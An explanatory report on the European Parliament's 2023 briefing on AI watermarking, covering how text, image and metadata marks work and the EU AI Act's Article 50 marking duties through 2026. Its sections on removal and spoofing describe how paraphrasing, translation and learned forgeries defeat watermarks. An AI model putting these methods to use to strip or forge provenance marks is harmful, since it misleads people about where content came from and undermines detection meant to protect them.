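# The European Parliament briefing "Generative AI and watermarking" (December 2023)

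## What the briefing is and what it argues

The European Parliament's *Generative AI and watermarking* is a briefing on ways of marking content made by artificial intelligence (AI) so that people or computers can later tell where it came from. Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, make new text, images, sound or video in response to a user's request. Tambiama Madiega (2023) wrote the briefing for the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), which published it in December 2023. In the same month, EU lawmakers reached a provisional deal on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and the deal included duties to make AI-generated content detectable.

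The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), established in 2013, is the Parliament's in-house research department. In *About EPRS*, it describes its mission as giving Members, their staff and the committees independent and objective analysis of EU policy. Dunn (2016), in *European Parliament Research Service EPRS*, lists its fixed publication formats: two-page notes for Members preparing for a plenary session, briefings of up to 12 pages, in-depth analyses of up to 36, and studies. Briefings are non-binding and are meant to orient legislators who have little time. EPRS documents carry a standard notice stating that the text is background material for Members and staff, that the author alone is responsible for the content, and that the opinions are not the Parliament's official position. The notice appears, for instance, on Boucher (2020), a study from the EPRS foresight unit, and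 on *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (EPRS, 2023).

The AI Act was not yet law when Madiega wrote the briefing. Madiega (2024) writes in *Artificial intelligence act* that the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and that lawmakers reached political agreement in December 2023. Between those dates, the Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees backed a heavily amended version by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The final regulation is dated 13 June 2024, so the briefing describes a political agreement whose final text was still half a year away.

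### Watermarks, metadata, labels and detectors

People often use "watermarking" for any method of tracing AI content. In *AI Watermarking* (2026), a study of policy documents, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues at Cornell, Columbia and New York University say this broad use of the term causes confusion in policy debates. Four methods need to be distinguished.

A watermark is a signal in the words, pixels or sound of a piece of content that software can detect but people normally do not notice. In an example from the think tank CEPA, a system writing text might use one of "start" and "begin" more often than the other where both would fit. Over a long passage, many such choices form a pattern that software can recognise.

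Metadata marking attaches a record of the content's origin to the file, sometimes with a cryptographic signature, without changing the content itself. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Google, OpenAI, Sony and the Associated Press, sets a standard for these records.

A visible label is a notice that a person can see or hear. Snapchat, for example, puts a small ghost icon on the images its AI generates.

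An after-the-fact detector is software that analyzes finished content and estimates whether AI produced it, without needing any mark. OpenAI once offered one for writing and later took it down.

Madiega's definition is close to the first of these. According to Whittaker's summary of it in *How do you know if content is AI-created?*, AI watermarking embeds a unique signal, invisible to humans, that lets a computer identify the output as AI-generated. The briefing also reviews explicit labels, visible watermarks and after-the-fact detectors, so it covers more than its title suggests. The list of methods has since grown, and the European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) distinguishes five for text alone, including logging, in which a provider keeps a record of what its system has produced.

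### The argument

Madiega writes that generative AI may bring innovation and higher productivity, but that people find it increasingly difficult to tell its output from human work, which could enable illegal and harmful conduct. Governments have therefore turned to marking AI-generated content. Madiega cites measures in China, the United States and the G7 group of large advanced economies before discussing the EU.

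The AI Act, as agreed in December 2023, gave both "providers" and "users" duties meant to let others detect AI-made content and trace where it came from. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. In the 2023 texts, a "user" is anyone who uses an AI system professionally, such as an advertising agency, not a member of the public who encounters the output. Madiega writes that meeting these obligations "will likely require use of watermarking techniques".

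This is a forecast about practice, and much of the argument depends on it. A law can require detectable content without requiring watermarks, and the final Act mentions them only as one example of machine-readable marking. The forecast is plausible mainly because the alternatives also have limitations. *Watermarking & generative AI*, by the digital-rights organisation Access Now, points out that copying and pasting a text easily removes a cryptographic mark, so any lasting mark has to be in the word choice, sentence structure or punctuation.

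Madiega finds that current watermarking techniques have strong limitations in technical implementation, accuracy and robustness. Accuracy problems include false positives, which are human-made works wrongly flagged as AI-generated. The briefing raises false positives in connection with after-the-fact detectors, where an error could lead to a student or journalist being wrongly accused of using AI. Robustness is a watermark's ability to survive changes to the content, and Madiega notes that people can manipulate, remove or alter both visible and invisible watermarks. Madiega also describes spoofing, in which an attacker writes a text without AI and gets the detector to report it as AI-generated, so even a watermark that perfectly resisted removal could mislead. "Technical implementation" is the vaguest of these limitations, and open-source software, discussed below, is probably the clearest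 example.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, reached much the same verdict. Its report *Generative AI Transparency* sets four requirements for a good method: efficiency, integrity of the data, robustness to alteration and protection against manipulation. It finds that metadata, watermarking, fingerprinting (keeping a compact digest of each output to compare against later) and detection all fall short of these requirements for text, audio, images and video. If so, the problem Madiega raises is harder to solve, because legislators cannot get around the weaknesses of watermarks by requiring another technique by law.

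Madiega concludes that developers and policymakers still need to find ways to build robust tools, agree standards and write implementation rules, rather than give up on marking. Standards matter because one company's detector may not be able to read another company's watermark. Some of this work had already begun, and Whittaker mentions a draft request from the Commission for European standards by January 2025, including standards on transparency towards the users of AI systems. But Madiega also assumes that better engineering and common rules can reduce the weaknesses of marking. That is a modest assumption for accidental damage to a mark, but a much bigger one when somebody is trying to remove or forge it.

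### Questions the briefing left open

Even a good watermark would leave some questions open, and Fábrega and colleagues quote several passages in which Madiega raises them. For example, somebody has to decide who can read the watermark signal and who judges "whether the content is AI-generated and whether it is misleading". A watermark detector can help only with judging whether content is AI-generated, since people can use AI to make an honest illustration or forge a photograph without it. The label can also mislead. Access Now gives the case of a dyslexic person who uses ChatGPT to make a text easier to read and then faces discrimination because a label credits the text to AI.

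Madiega suggests that detection could be open to the public, so that anyone could find out whether an AI model had generated all or part of an item. A newspaper or a voter could then check a suspicious item without going through the company that made the tool. But many schemes need a secret key to read the mark, and Fábrega and colleagues point out that users would still have to trust the party that holds the key and runs the detector, which could give false answers. A public detector also helps forgers, who can keep editing a copy and testing it until the detector no longer finds the mark. As of September 2025, Fábrega and colleagues knew of three companies that had deployed invisible watermarks. Amazon offered a public detector, but Google and Meta did not.

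The phrase "wholly or in part" also sets a demanding standard. CEPA notes that a text watermark can show only that a language model was probably involved, not whether it wrote the passage, edited it or checked its grammar. In Access Now's view, a missing watermark does not prove that a human made the content and should prompt a closer look at the source.

Anyone can download an open-source model, change it and pass it on, and Madiega asks how authorities and industry could enforce watermarking when many versions of the same software are in circulation. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can add the mark before the user sees the output. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* explains that people who run an open model themselves control the step at which words are selected, so they can leave the watermark out. A mark built into the model would also have to survive common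 modifications, such as further training or merging with another model. Fábrega and colleagues write that no existing watermark for open models resists trivial removal, and they consider it unclear whether one ever could. They also point out that the organisation that created the model and the one that hosts a modified copy may be different, so a duty on "the provider" leaves unclear which of them is responsible for unmarked output.

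Visible labels don't require a detector, but they depend on people noticing them. Madiega observes that users largely ignore notice-and-consent disclosures such as cookie banners. They could easily come to ignore labels too if every AI-assisted image carried one. In *In Transparency We Trust?*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation, Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh (2024) similarly argue that labels and audible warnings rely on the recipient's perception and motivation, and may do little about harm that has already occurred.

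In the briefing's most unusual proposal, Madiega responds that industry should design AI language to be recognizable as such, using wording that people intuitively associate with machines and avoiding wording that they wrongly take as a sign of a human. An assistant might, for instance, never mention a childhood or being tired. Readers could then identify AI language by its style, without looking for a notice or running a program. Fábrega and colleagues call the suggestion intriguing. But it suits text and speech better than pictures, users could reword the output, and a company selling a natural-sounding assistant has little reason to make it sound artificial.

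The briefing also considers watermarking human work to protect copyright. The EU's Copyright Directive allows rights-holders to opt out of having their works used to train AI models, and Madiega writes that invisible watermarking would let them rely on this mechanism. A signal inside a picture remains in each copy, unlike a reservation posted on the artist's website. The watermark might also provide evidence afterwards. *Digital watermark*, from France's data protection authority, the CNIL, describes the theoretical possibility that when an AI system reproduces a watermarked document, the watermark also appears in the output. The watermark affects training only if developers look for it and respect it.

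Finally, Madiega holds that watermarking will not be enough by itself. The briefing also calls for mandatory documentation and transparency for foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products run), pre-release tests, third-party audits, human rights impact assessments, and media literacy campaigns. Most of these measures apply before anyone has used the model, when there is no content to mark, while media literacy campaigns prepare people for unlabelled fakes.

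### How others have used it

Whittaker wrote for the law firm Burges Salmon and treated the briefing as practical guidance for organisations that buy, develop or deploy generative AI. His summary highlights commercial uses of watermarks that people debating fakes tend to overlook, such as tracking content so that its owners receive royalties. It wrongly defines a false positive as AI content that an algorithm takes for human work, which is a false negative.

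Fábrega and colleagues used the briefing as evidence of how policymakers talk about the subject. They collected 49 documents from the United States and the EU, of which 43 were bills or laws and six were other policy papers. The six were Madiega's briefing, a second Parliament briefing and four American documents. One passage in their study groups Madiega's briefing with papers that focus on elections, although its official summary does not mention them. The same section later describes the briefing accurately as a review of marking methods, with open questions about false positives and robustness.

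Critics of the AI Act made the most pointed use of the briefing. In *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Lisinska and Castro quote the sentence on "strong technical limitations and drawbacks" as something that "even" the Parliament's own research service had found. The quotation is accurate, though the judgement is Madiega's and not the institution's. They argue that the EU's AI Office should apply the watermarking obligations only to types of media for which the technology is provably secure and robust, because ineffective marks could confuse consumers and draw effort away from other work against misinformation. They also report an unnamed Commission official's explanation that lawmakers passed the obligations expecting the technology to mature. Madiega is closer to the official's position, taking the coming obligations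 as given and calling for better tools and standards to go with them.

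## How watermarks work and where they fail

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Often several tokens would fit about equally well, like "start" and "begin" in CEPA's example, and a text watermark biases the choice between them.

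### The green-list watermark

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) describes one of the first methods for watermarking text from a language model, and much later work builds on it. Before the model picks a token, software combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a random-looking number, then uses that number to sort the vocabulary into a "green list" of favoured tokens and a "red list" of the rest. It adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, and the model draws its next token as usual. Because the lists change with each preceding token, no single word becomes suspiciously common.

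The bonus matters most when several tokens have similar probabilities. Suppose two tokens, one green and one red, are equally likely. A bonus of 2, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues used in their tests, raises the green token's chance from 50% to about 88%. But if a red token has a 99% chance, as "Obama" might after "Barack", the bonus lowers that chance only to about 93%.

A detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens and calculates how far the count exceeds what chance would produce:

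z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. Gamma (γ) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, which is also the share of green tokens to expect in unmarked text. The score z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds the number expected in unmarked text.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green, so γ is 0.5. If 130 of a text's 200 tokens are green, against an expected 100, z is 30/√50, or about 4.24. Only about 1 in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high. If 26 of a text's 40 tokens are green, the share is also 65%, but z is only 6/√10, or about 1.90. About 3 in 100 unmarked texts would reach that score, so the shorter text gives much weaker evidence of a watermark.

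Whoever runs the detector has to choose the score at which it reports a watermark. The table shows how many of a million texts written by people would be wrongly flagged at each of four thresholds, and how many green tokens a text would need to reach each one.

| Threshold (z) | False positives per million human texts | Green tokens needed out of 200 | Green tokens needed out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
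| 1.90 | about 29,000 | 114 | 26 |
| 2.33 | about 10,000 | 117 | 28 |
| 4.00 | about 30 | 129 | 33 |
| 4.75 | about 1 | 134 | 36 |

The 200-token text with 130 green tokens passes the threshold of 4 but not the one-in-a-million threshold. The 40-token text passes only the lowest threshold, at which the detector would also flag about 29,000 of the human texts.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the threshold of 4 on about 500 watermarked texts of 200 tokens each, written by a small model called OPT-1.3B. The texts contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector identified 98.4% of the texts as watermarked.

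### SynthID-Text

Giving green tokens a bonus changes the model's probabilities, which can make its writing slightly worse. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that can avoid this by choosing each token through a small tournament.

The software first draws several candidates for the next token, for example eight, using the model's own probabilities. The same token can appear more than once. The software calculates a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate from the key and the previous four tokens, then pairs the candidates at random. The higher score wins each match, and a random choice settles ties. The four winners go on to a second round with new scores, two go on to a third, and the last one left becomes the next token. Google's experiments generally used 30 rounds. To detect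 the watermark, software recalculates the scores of all the tokens in a text and averages them. The average tends to be higher if the text is watermarked.

With two candidates in each match, the method is "non-distortionary", meaning that each token is as likely to appear as it would be without the watermark, averaged over the random scores. This is because both candidates are drawn from the model's own probabilities and each is equally likely to get the higher score. A small drawback is that the model's answers to the same prompt become more alike. Matches with more than two candidates produce a stronger signal but lower the quality of the text.

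Google tested the non-distortionary setting on users of its chatbot, Gemini. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, and compared the ratings of nearly 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant. This is good evidence that users did not find the watermarked answers worse, although thumbs-up ratings are coarse and might not reflect an occasional error in a computer program. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) also points out that Google ran the comparison itself and published only overall figures.

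### Why code carries little signal

A text watermark works only where the model has more than one plausible next token. In many computer programs, the characters `for (i=0; i<n;` are almost always followed by `i++`, so all eight candidates in a tournament would probably be the same token, and the winner would carry no information about the key. Short factual answers have the same problem. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, so progress in AI may weaken text watermarks.

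In September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues measured the effects on quality and detection. They ran the public version of SynthID-Text, in its non-distortionary setting, on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 open-ended prompts, they generated a watermarked and an unwatermarked answer from the same random starting point. They generated a second unwatermarked answer from a different starting point to see how much ordinary answers differ by chance. They did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each.

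| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked code that passed its tests | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Unwatermarked code that passed its tests | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Watermarked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Watermarked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Separation of marked from unmarked prose (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Separation of marked from unmarked code | 0.55 | 0.57 |

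The watermark had no measurable effect on the quality of prose. In a blind comparison, an AI judge gave the watermarked answers a win rate of 50.1% on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama. On code, the watermark made no clear difference to Gemma but lowered Llama's performance by 3.1 percentage points, and the loss could be slightly more than five points within the margin of error.

Detection was much less impressive, with the detector missing most of the 200-token prose even though the rates in the table allow 1% false positives. Kirchenbauer and colleagues did far better at a much stricter threshold, but their watermark distorted the probabilities, and their small, older model was probably less certain of its next token. Nemecek and colleagues also used the simple average score, while Google's public software includes a trained detector that might find more.

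The detector did little better than guessing on code. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were character-for-character identical with and without the watermark. Most samples were also short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens. Regulators therefore have more reason to worry that the watermark will go undetected than programmers have to worry that it will spoil their code.

### Images, video and sound

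*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), an expert study the Commission ordered, reviews the equivalent methods for images. Images, video and audio usually have more room for a hidden signal than text, so their watermarks can carry a longer message, such as the model version.

Some methods add a watermark to a finished picture, often by making small changes to its patterns of light and colour. Others add it while the model is making the picture. Many image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into an image. One method, Tree-Ring, hides a pattern in that starting noise, and its detector works backwards from the picture to estimate the noise and look for the pattern. Another, Stable Signature, trains part of the generator so that all its images contain the same hidden signature.

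Video watermarks have to survive compression and changes between frames. VideoSeal, an open-source system, calculates a watermark once every few frames and spreads it to the frames in between. Fritz considers it a strong candidate for AI-generated video, but reports that it can leave small visible flaws in flat areas or during rapid motion. Most other video watermarks come from copyright protection, and few researchers have tested them on AI-generated content. Audio watermarks work on the same principle.

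Signed metadata relies on cryptography rather than statistical patterns. The provider's software calculates a digest of the file, attaches a statement such as "generated by AI" and signs both with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has changed the file or the statement. False positives are very rare, and forging the signature without the private key is practically impossible. But even cropping or compressing a picture can break the signature, and a screenshot does not include the metadata.

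A valid signature doesn't prove that the signed information is true. The C2PA standard doesn't require anyone to verify the information before signing it, so a dishonest signer can sign false information. Fritz recommends that providers use both signed metadata and a watermark where they can. The metadata gives a clear statement as long as it stays with the file, and the watermark may survive if someone removes the metadata.

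### False positives

The after-the-fact detectors that concerned Madiega classify a text by its style or predictability. A watermark detector tests for the trace of a particular key, so its operator can choose an error rate in advance. This helps people whose plain or formulaic writing resembles a machine's.

The real false positive rate can be higher than the chosen one, however, because the z formula is an approximation that underestimates false positives in short texts. An exact calculation for the 40-token example gives about 4 false positives in 100, not 3. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), which proposes a rival test, reports a similar problem in practice. At three thresholds, the z-test wrongly flagged 56, 34 and 12 of 500 texts, each time more than theory predicted. Repetition can also cause errors. If a pair of words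 happens to count as green, a person who uses it often will collect green tokens by accident. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated sequence only once.

Giovanni Puccetti, who wrote the European Commission's expert study on text, notes that researchers usually report how much AI text a method detects at a false-positive rate of 1%. A method with that rate would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million human-written texts. Puccetti says a rate below one in a million may be preferable for providers with heavy traffic. But a stricter threshold misses more AI text, and the detection rates that Nemecek and colleagues measured were already low at a 1% false-positive rate.

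Mixed authorship is harder to handle. If someone writes a letter and asks a chatbot to improve it, the result is only partly watermarked, and Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for such texts. Google's public detector can at least return "uncertain" as well as "watermarked" or "unwatermarked".

### Removal and the cost of robustness

Text watermarks survive light editing fairly well. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 tokens, all of them green, in which an attacker replaces 200. Each replacement can also affect the token after it, so up to 400 tokens could turn red. Even then z would be about 6.3, far above the threshold. Real watermarked text contains fewer green tokens, so it tolerates fewer replacements. Puccetti rates text watermarks in the middle of a five-point scale for resilience to editing, meaning that an editor must change a moderate share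 of the words to weaken detection.

Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that having a second AI model paraphrase a text greatly weakens its watermark, and that translating the text removes it. For images, Fritz finds that good watermarks can withstand ordinary compression, resizing and modest cropping, but he finds it hard to imagine one that would fully withstand another AI system recreating the picture. Removal is also hard to notice, because the picture looks normal and nothing shows that it ever had a watermark.

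A provider can make the watermark stronger, but this usually lowers quality. In the green-list method, the size of the bonus controls the strength. According to *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), a high enough bonus makes the model choose only green tokens, which improves robustness but harms the text. The model might then be unable to write "Obama" after "Barack" because "Obama" was on the red list. Tree-Ring's pattern in the starting noise also makes images worse and less varied.

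Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, asked whether better engineering could ever solve the problem. They call a watermark "strong" if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the output. They proved that no strong watermark can exist under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether a changed answer is still as good a response to the prompt as the original.
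- The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often and that, over many steps, can lead to a wide range of other good answers.

A detector with few false positives can flag only a small share of all good answers as watermarked, so an attacker who keeps changing an answer while keeping it good will very probably reach an unmarked one. The proof holds even if the attacker doesn't know the key or the watermarking method and has only a weaker model.

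The new answer has to be as good as the old one, but it can mean something different. A student who wants a passing essay may not care which argument it makes. The result threatens the watermark less when someone needs to keep a particular text almost word for word, because there are fewer alternatives.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack on three text watermarks with Llama2-7B. Average z-scores fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7, and GPT-4 judged the altered texts only slightly worse than the originals. However, Puccetti reports that Harel-Canada and colleagues found in systematic tests in 2025 that watermarks can resist this attack in practice. Their finding does not invalidate the proof, but it suggests that its assumptions are harder to meet than they look. Zhang and colleagues expect the assumptions to become easier to meet as AI models improve.

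The proof also allows for "weak" watermarks, which survive only certain kinds of change. These can still identify copied text, help developers keep AI output out of their training data, and make large-scale deception harder.

### Spoofing

Robustness can make spoofing easier. If a watermark survives small edits, someone can change a few words in a chatbot's harmless answer to make it dangerous or offensive, and the detector would still link the text to the provider. Puccetti therefore sees robustness and resistance to forgery as conflicting goals.

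An attacker may also learn to imitate a watermark without the key. Puccetti cites research in which people could learn enough of a watermark's pattern to make forgery practical by using the watermarked model repeatedly. He still considers text watermarks fairly hard to learn, because learning them takes considerable expertise. Fritz describes similar attacks on images, which could make a genuine photograph look AI-generated and give the person in it an excuse to deny what it shows.

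One response is to use two watermarks. Fritz suggests a strict one that breaks when someone edits the content, for secure verification, and a more tolerant one for general detection. Signed metadata could replace the strict watermark, but an attacker can delete the metadata, edit the text and leave only the tolerant watermark.

### Open-source models

Anyone who runs an open model can switch off the green-list method or SynthID-Text, so Puccetti considers "structural marking" the best option for such models. It builds the signal into the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A developer can include watermarked text in the training data, and the model then tends to reproduce the pattern by itself. In one study that Puccetti cites, marking 5% of the training data was enough. Another method, GaussMark, adds small random amounts to some of the parameters without extra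 training.

These signals are weaker than ordinary watermarks, and a detector needs longer texts to find them. Further training can also remove them, though this requires powerful hardware that most casual users lack but a well-funded group could obtain.

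## The AI Act's marking duties from the 2023 deal to 2026

### From labelling deepfakes to marking all output

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. Article 52 of the proposal required people who used an AI system to make a deepfake to disclose that it was artificial. Deepfakes meant images, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and falsely appear authentic. The rule did not cover text, and it placed no such duty on the companies that built the systems. The proposal also had no general requirement to mark AI output.

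The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, adopted its position in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release. It kept users responsible for disclosing deepfakes and rewrote the exception for free expression to cover evidently creative, satirical, artistic or fictional works. In its June 2023 position, the Parliament extended the duty to text and called for a clearly visible label that named the deepfake's maker where possible. But it also relied on users to disclose, and those who want to deceive people are the least likely to do so.

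The duty on providers to mark their systems' output emerged from negotiations between the EU institutions later in 2023, so it was new when Madiega described it. It required the first step to be taken by the provider, which usually has no motive to hide where the content came from. The final Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, renumbered the article as Article 50 and replaced "user" with "deployer".

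### What providers must do

Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The European Commission (2026) treats these as two requirements in its guidelines on Article 50, so a provider that marks its output but offers no way to detect the mark does not comply.

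Providers may use a mark that another company built into the underlying model, but they remain responsible for the result. This partly settles the question that Fábrega and colleagues raised about open models. A company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's open model is responsible for any unmarked output. The rule does little about a person who runs the same model privately.

Under the Act, providers need not mark output if the system only assists with standard editing, does not substantially alter the material it receives, or is authorised by law for use against crime. According to the European Commission's examples, correcting grammar, removing red-eye from a photograph and translating a text are exempt, but summarising a text, rewriting it in another style and removing a person from a picture are not. The dyslexic writer in Access Now's example could therefore have a chatbot correct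 the spelling without a mark, but a rewrite of the whole text would have to be marked.

The exemption for translation is awkward, because translation removes a text watermark. Someone could have one system write an article in English and another translate it into French, and the translation system's provider would not have to mark the French version.

The guidelines also exclude source code, very short output such as image captions, and material that only machines read from the marking duty. The Commission's reason is that Article 50 is meant to keep people from being deceived. Excluding code also means that providers do not have to mark the kind of text in which watermarks work worst.

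### What deployers must do

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, and to disclose AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must do so clearly and no later than the audience's first exposure to the content. A deployer cannot rely on the provider's machine-readable mark, because people cannot see or hear it.

The European Commission reads "deepfake" broadly, so the person or place depicted need not exist, as long as it plausibly could. A cloned voice of a podcast presenter counts, as does an advertising image that makes a product look better than it is. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not count because it has no potential to mislead. The deployer's intention does not matter. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, deployers need only disclose the deepfake in a way that does not spoil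 the work.

The duty on text has a much larger exception. A publisher need not label an AI-written article if it has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it, though the company that provides the writing tool must still mark the text. People who make deepfakes for non-professional purposes are not deployers, so the provider's mark may be the only sign of their content's origin.

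### Four criteria and a limit

Providers' technical solutions must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. The table restates in simpler words what the Commission means by each criterion, with an example of how a mark could fail it.

| Criterion | Meaning | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The provider can detect its marks, and people can use the result to recognise its AI output | The detector returns a score that an ordinary reader cannot interpret |
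| Reliable | Detection is accurate under normal conditions, across different kinds of content | The detector flags an essay that a student wrote |
| Robust | Detection stays accurate after common changes and deliberate attacks | A screenshot or a paraphrase removes the mark |
| Interoperable | Detection works across companies and marking techniques | A journalist has to try every company's detector in turn |

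Providers have to meet these criteria only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The European Commission says that feasibility is objective and does not depend on one company's resources, although cost is considered separately. Providers do not have to use a technique that nobody has yet developed or put on the market.

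This limit matters most for text. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, a November 2025 paper, compared the main kinds of text watermark with the four criteria and found that none yet satisfied all of them. Researchers had studied robustness and detection extensively but had hardly considered interoperability. The limit means the Act doesn't require chatbot providers to do what none of them could, but regulators have to decide how much failure to accept.

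Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm William Fry. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two limits applies. The Act also covers providers established outside the EU if they put systems on the EU market, according to the amended text set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

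### The timetable

The general start date for Article 50 was 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, EU lawmakers amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Providers of generative systems placed on the market before 2 August were given until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. According to the amendment's recitals, they needed time to adapt without disrupting the market.

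| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | The Commission publishes the final Code of Practice |
| 20 July 2026 | The Commission publishes its guidelines |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Deployers must label, and providers of new systems must mark |
| 2 December 2026 | Providers of older systems must mark |
| 2 February 2027 | Signatories of the Code must make their watermark detectors interoperable |

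The extra four months did not apply to deployers. An advertising agency had to label its deepfakes from August, even if its image generator did not mark its output until December. Companies also had little time to work with the final guidelines. In a communication of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) approved their content but said they would apply only from formal adoption, once all the translations were ready.

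The Digital Omnibus also settled who enforces the duty. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, has sole responsibility for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions. This covers most of the best-known chatbots. The Office is also responsible for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other providers and deployers. The AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company under its supervision that ignores a decision.

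### Does the law require watermarks?

Article 50 does not mention watermarks. Recital 133, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists them as a possible technique, along with metadata, cryptographic proof of origin, logging and fingerprints. The European Commission confirms that a provider may use one technique or several, as long as the whole solution meets the four criteria.

Madiega's forecast has nevertheless largely held up in practice, because the Code of Practice makes watermarks a standard part of compliance.

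### The Code of Practice

The Code is a voluntary set of methods for complying with Article 50. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2025 and involved more than 187 participants. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out the final commitments, with one section for providers and another for deployers.

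Providers have to mark images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs with at least two layers. The first is digitally signed metadata recording that AI generated or manipulated the content. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, notes that only C2PA meets the Code's conditions for this layer, although the Code does not name it. The second is an imperceptible watermark. Providers may add logging or fingerprinting, but neither is sufficient alone. After-the-fact detectors are also optional because the drafters did not consider them mature enough, which supports Madiega's concern about wrongful accusations.

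Plain text, such as an answer in a chat window, cannot carry metadata, so the Code requires only a watermark for it, even though watermarks are weakest in text. Bontcheva and colleagues exempt text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 English words) because current methods often cannot mark it with even basic reliability. They expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. A fake product review or a political comment can easily be shorter than the threshold, so much of the text people might use for manipulation online needs no mark. Nemecek and colleagues found that a detector can still miss much of the watermarked prose above the threshold.

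Providers must also offer a free detection tool. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if the tool is expensive to run, but authorities, journalists, researchers and civil society groups always have free access. The Code prohibits providers from keeping copies of the content people submit.

For plain text, a provider may restrict the watermark detector to verified experts, since its results could mislead the public. This is a reasonable precaution against false accusations, but ordinary readers may be unable to check a text themselves. Madiega suggests that anyone should be able to find out whether AI produced something, but public access to such checks is only optional for plain text, while it is available for pictures.

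Metadata already has a common standard, but watermarks do not. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together in at least one of four ways:

- a common interface that sends a query to the right company's detector;
- a "signpost", a publicly readable mark in the content that indicates which detector to use;
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories and open to others;
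- another solution that works comparably well.

The law firm Freshfields compared the final text with the earlier drafts in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). It reports that the second draft would have required a publicly readable watermark in audio, images and video. This watermark is now one of the four options. The drafters also dropped a scheme that would have made deployers distinguish "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content. Deployers can use a free EU icon built around the letters "AI", or an equivalent label. For audio, they can use a short spoken notice at the beginning.

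The Code requires providers to show "low" error rates on varied samples but sets no maximum. Providers must also measure how well their marks survive cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing and repeated translation. Research suggests that text watermarks usually do not survive paraphrasing or repeated translation, so providers will depend on the qualifier "to the extent technically feasible". Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers can use their own.

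### Who signed

According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, did so the next day. The advantages of signing are mainly practical. The Commission says that enforcement will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, says that companies that do not sign will have to justify their own measures to the authorities. But following a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, according to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation.

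The European Commission (2026) lists 266 signatories as of 18 November. Of these, 103 signed the providers' section and 219 signed the deployers' section, with some signing both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the providers' section. The list does not include Amazon, Apple, Midjourney or xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The law binds these four companies just as it binds signatories if they offer generative systems in the EU, and they may mark their output without having signed.

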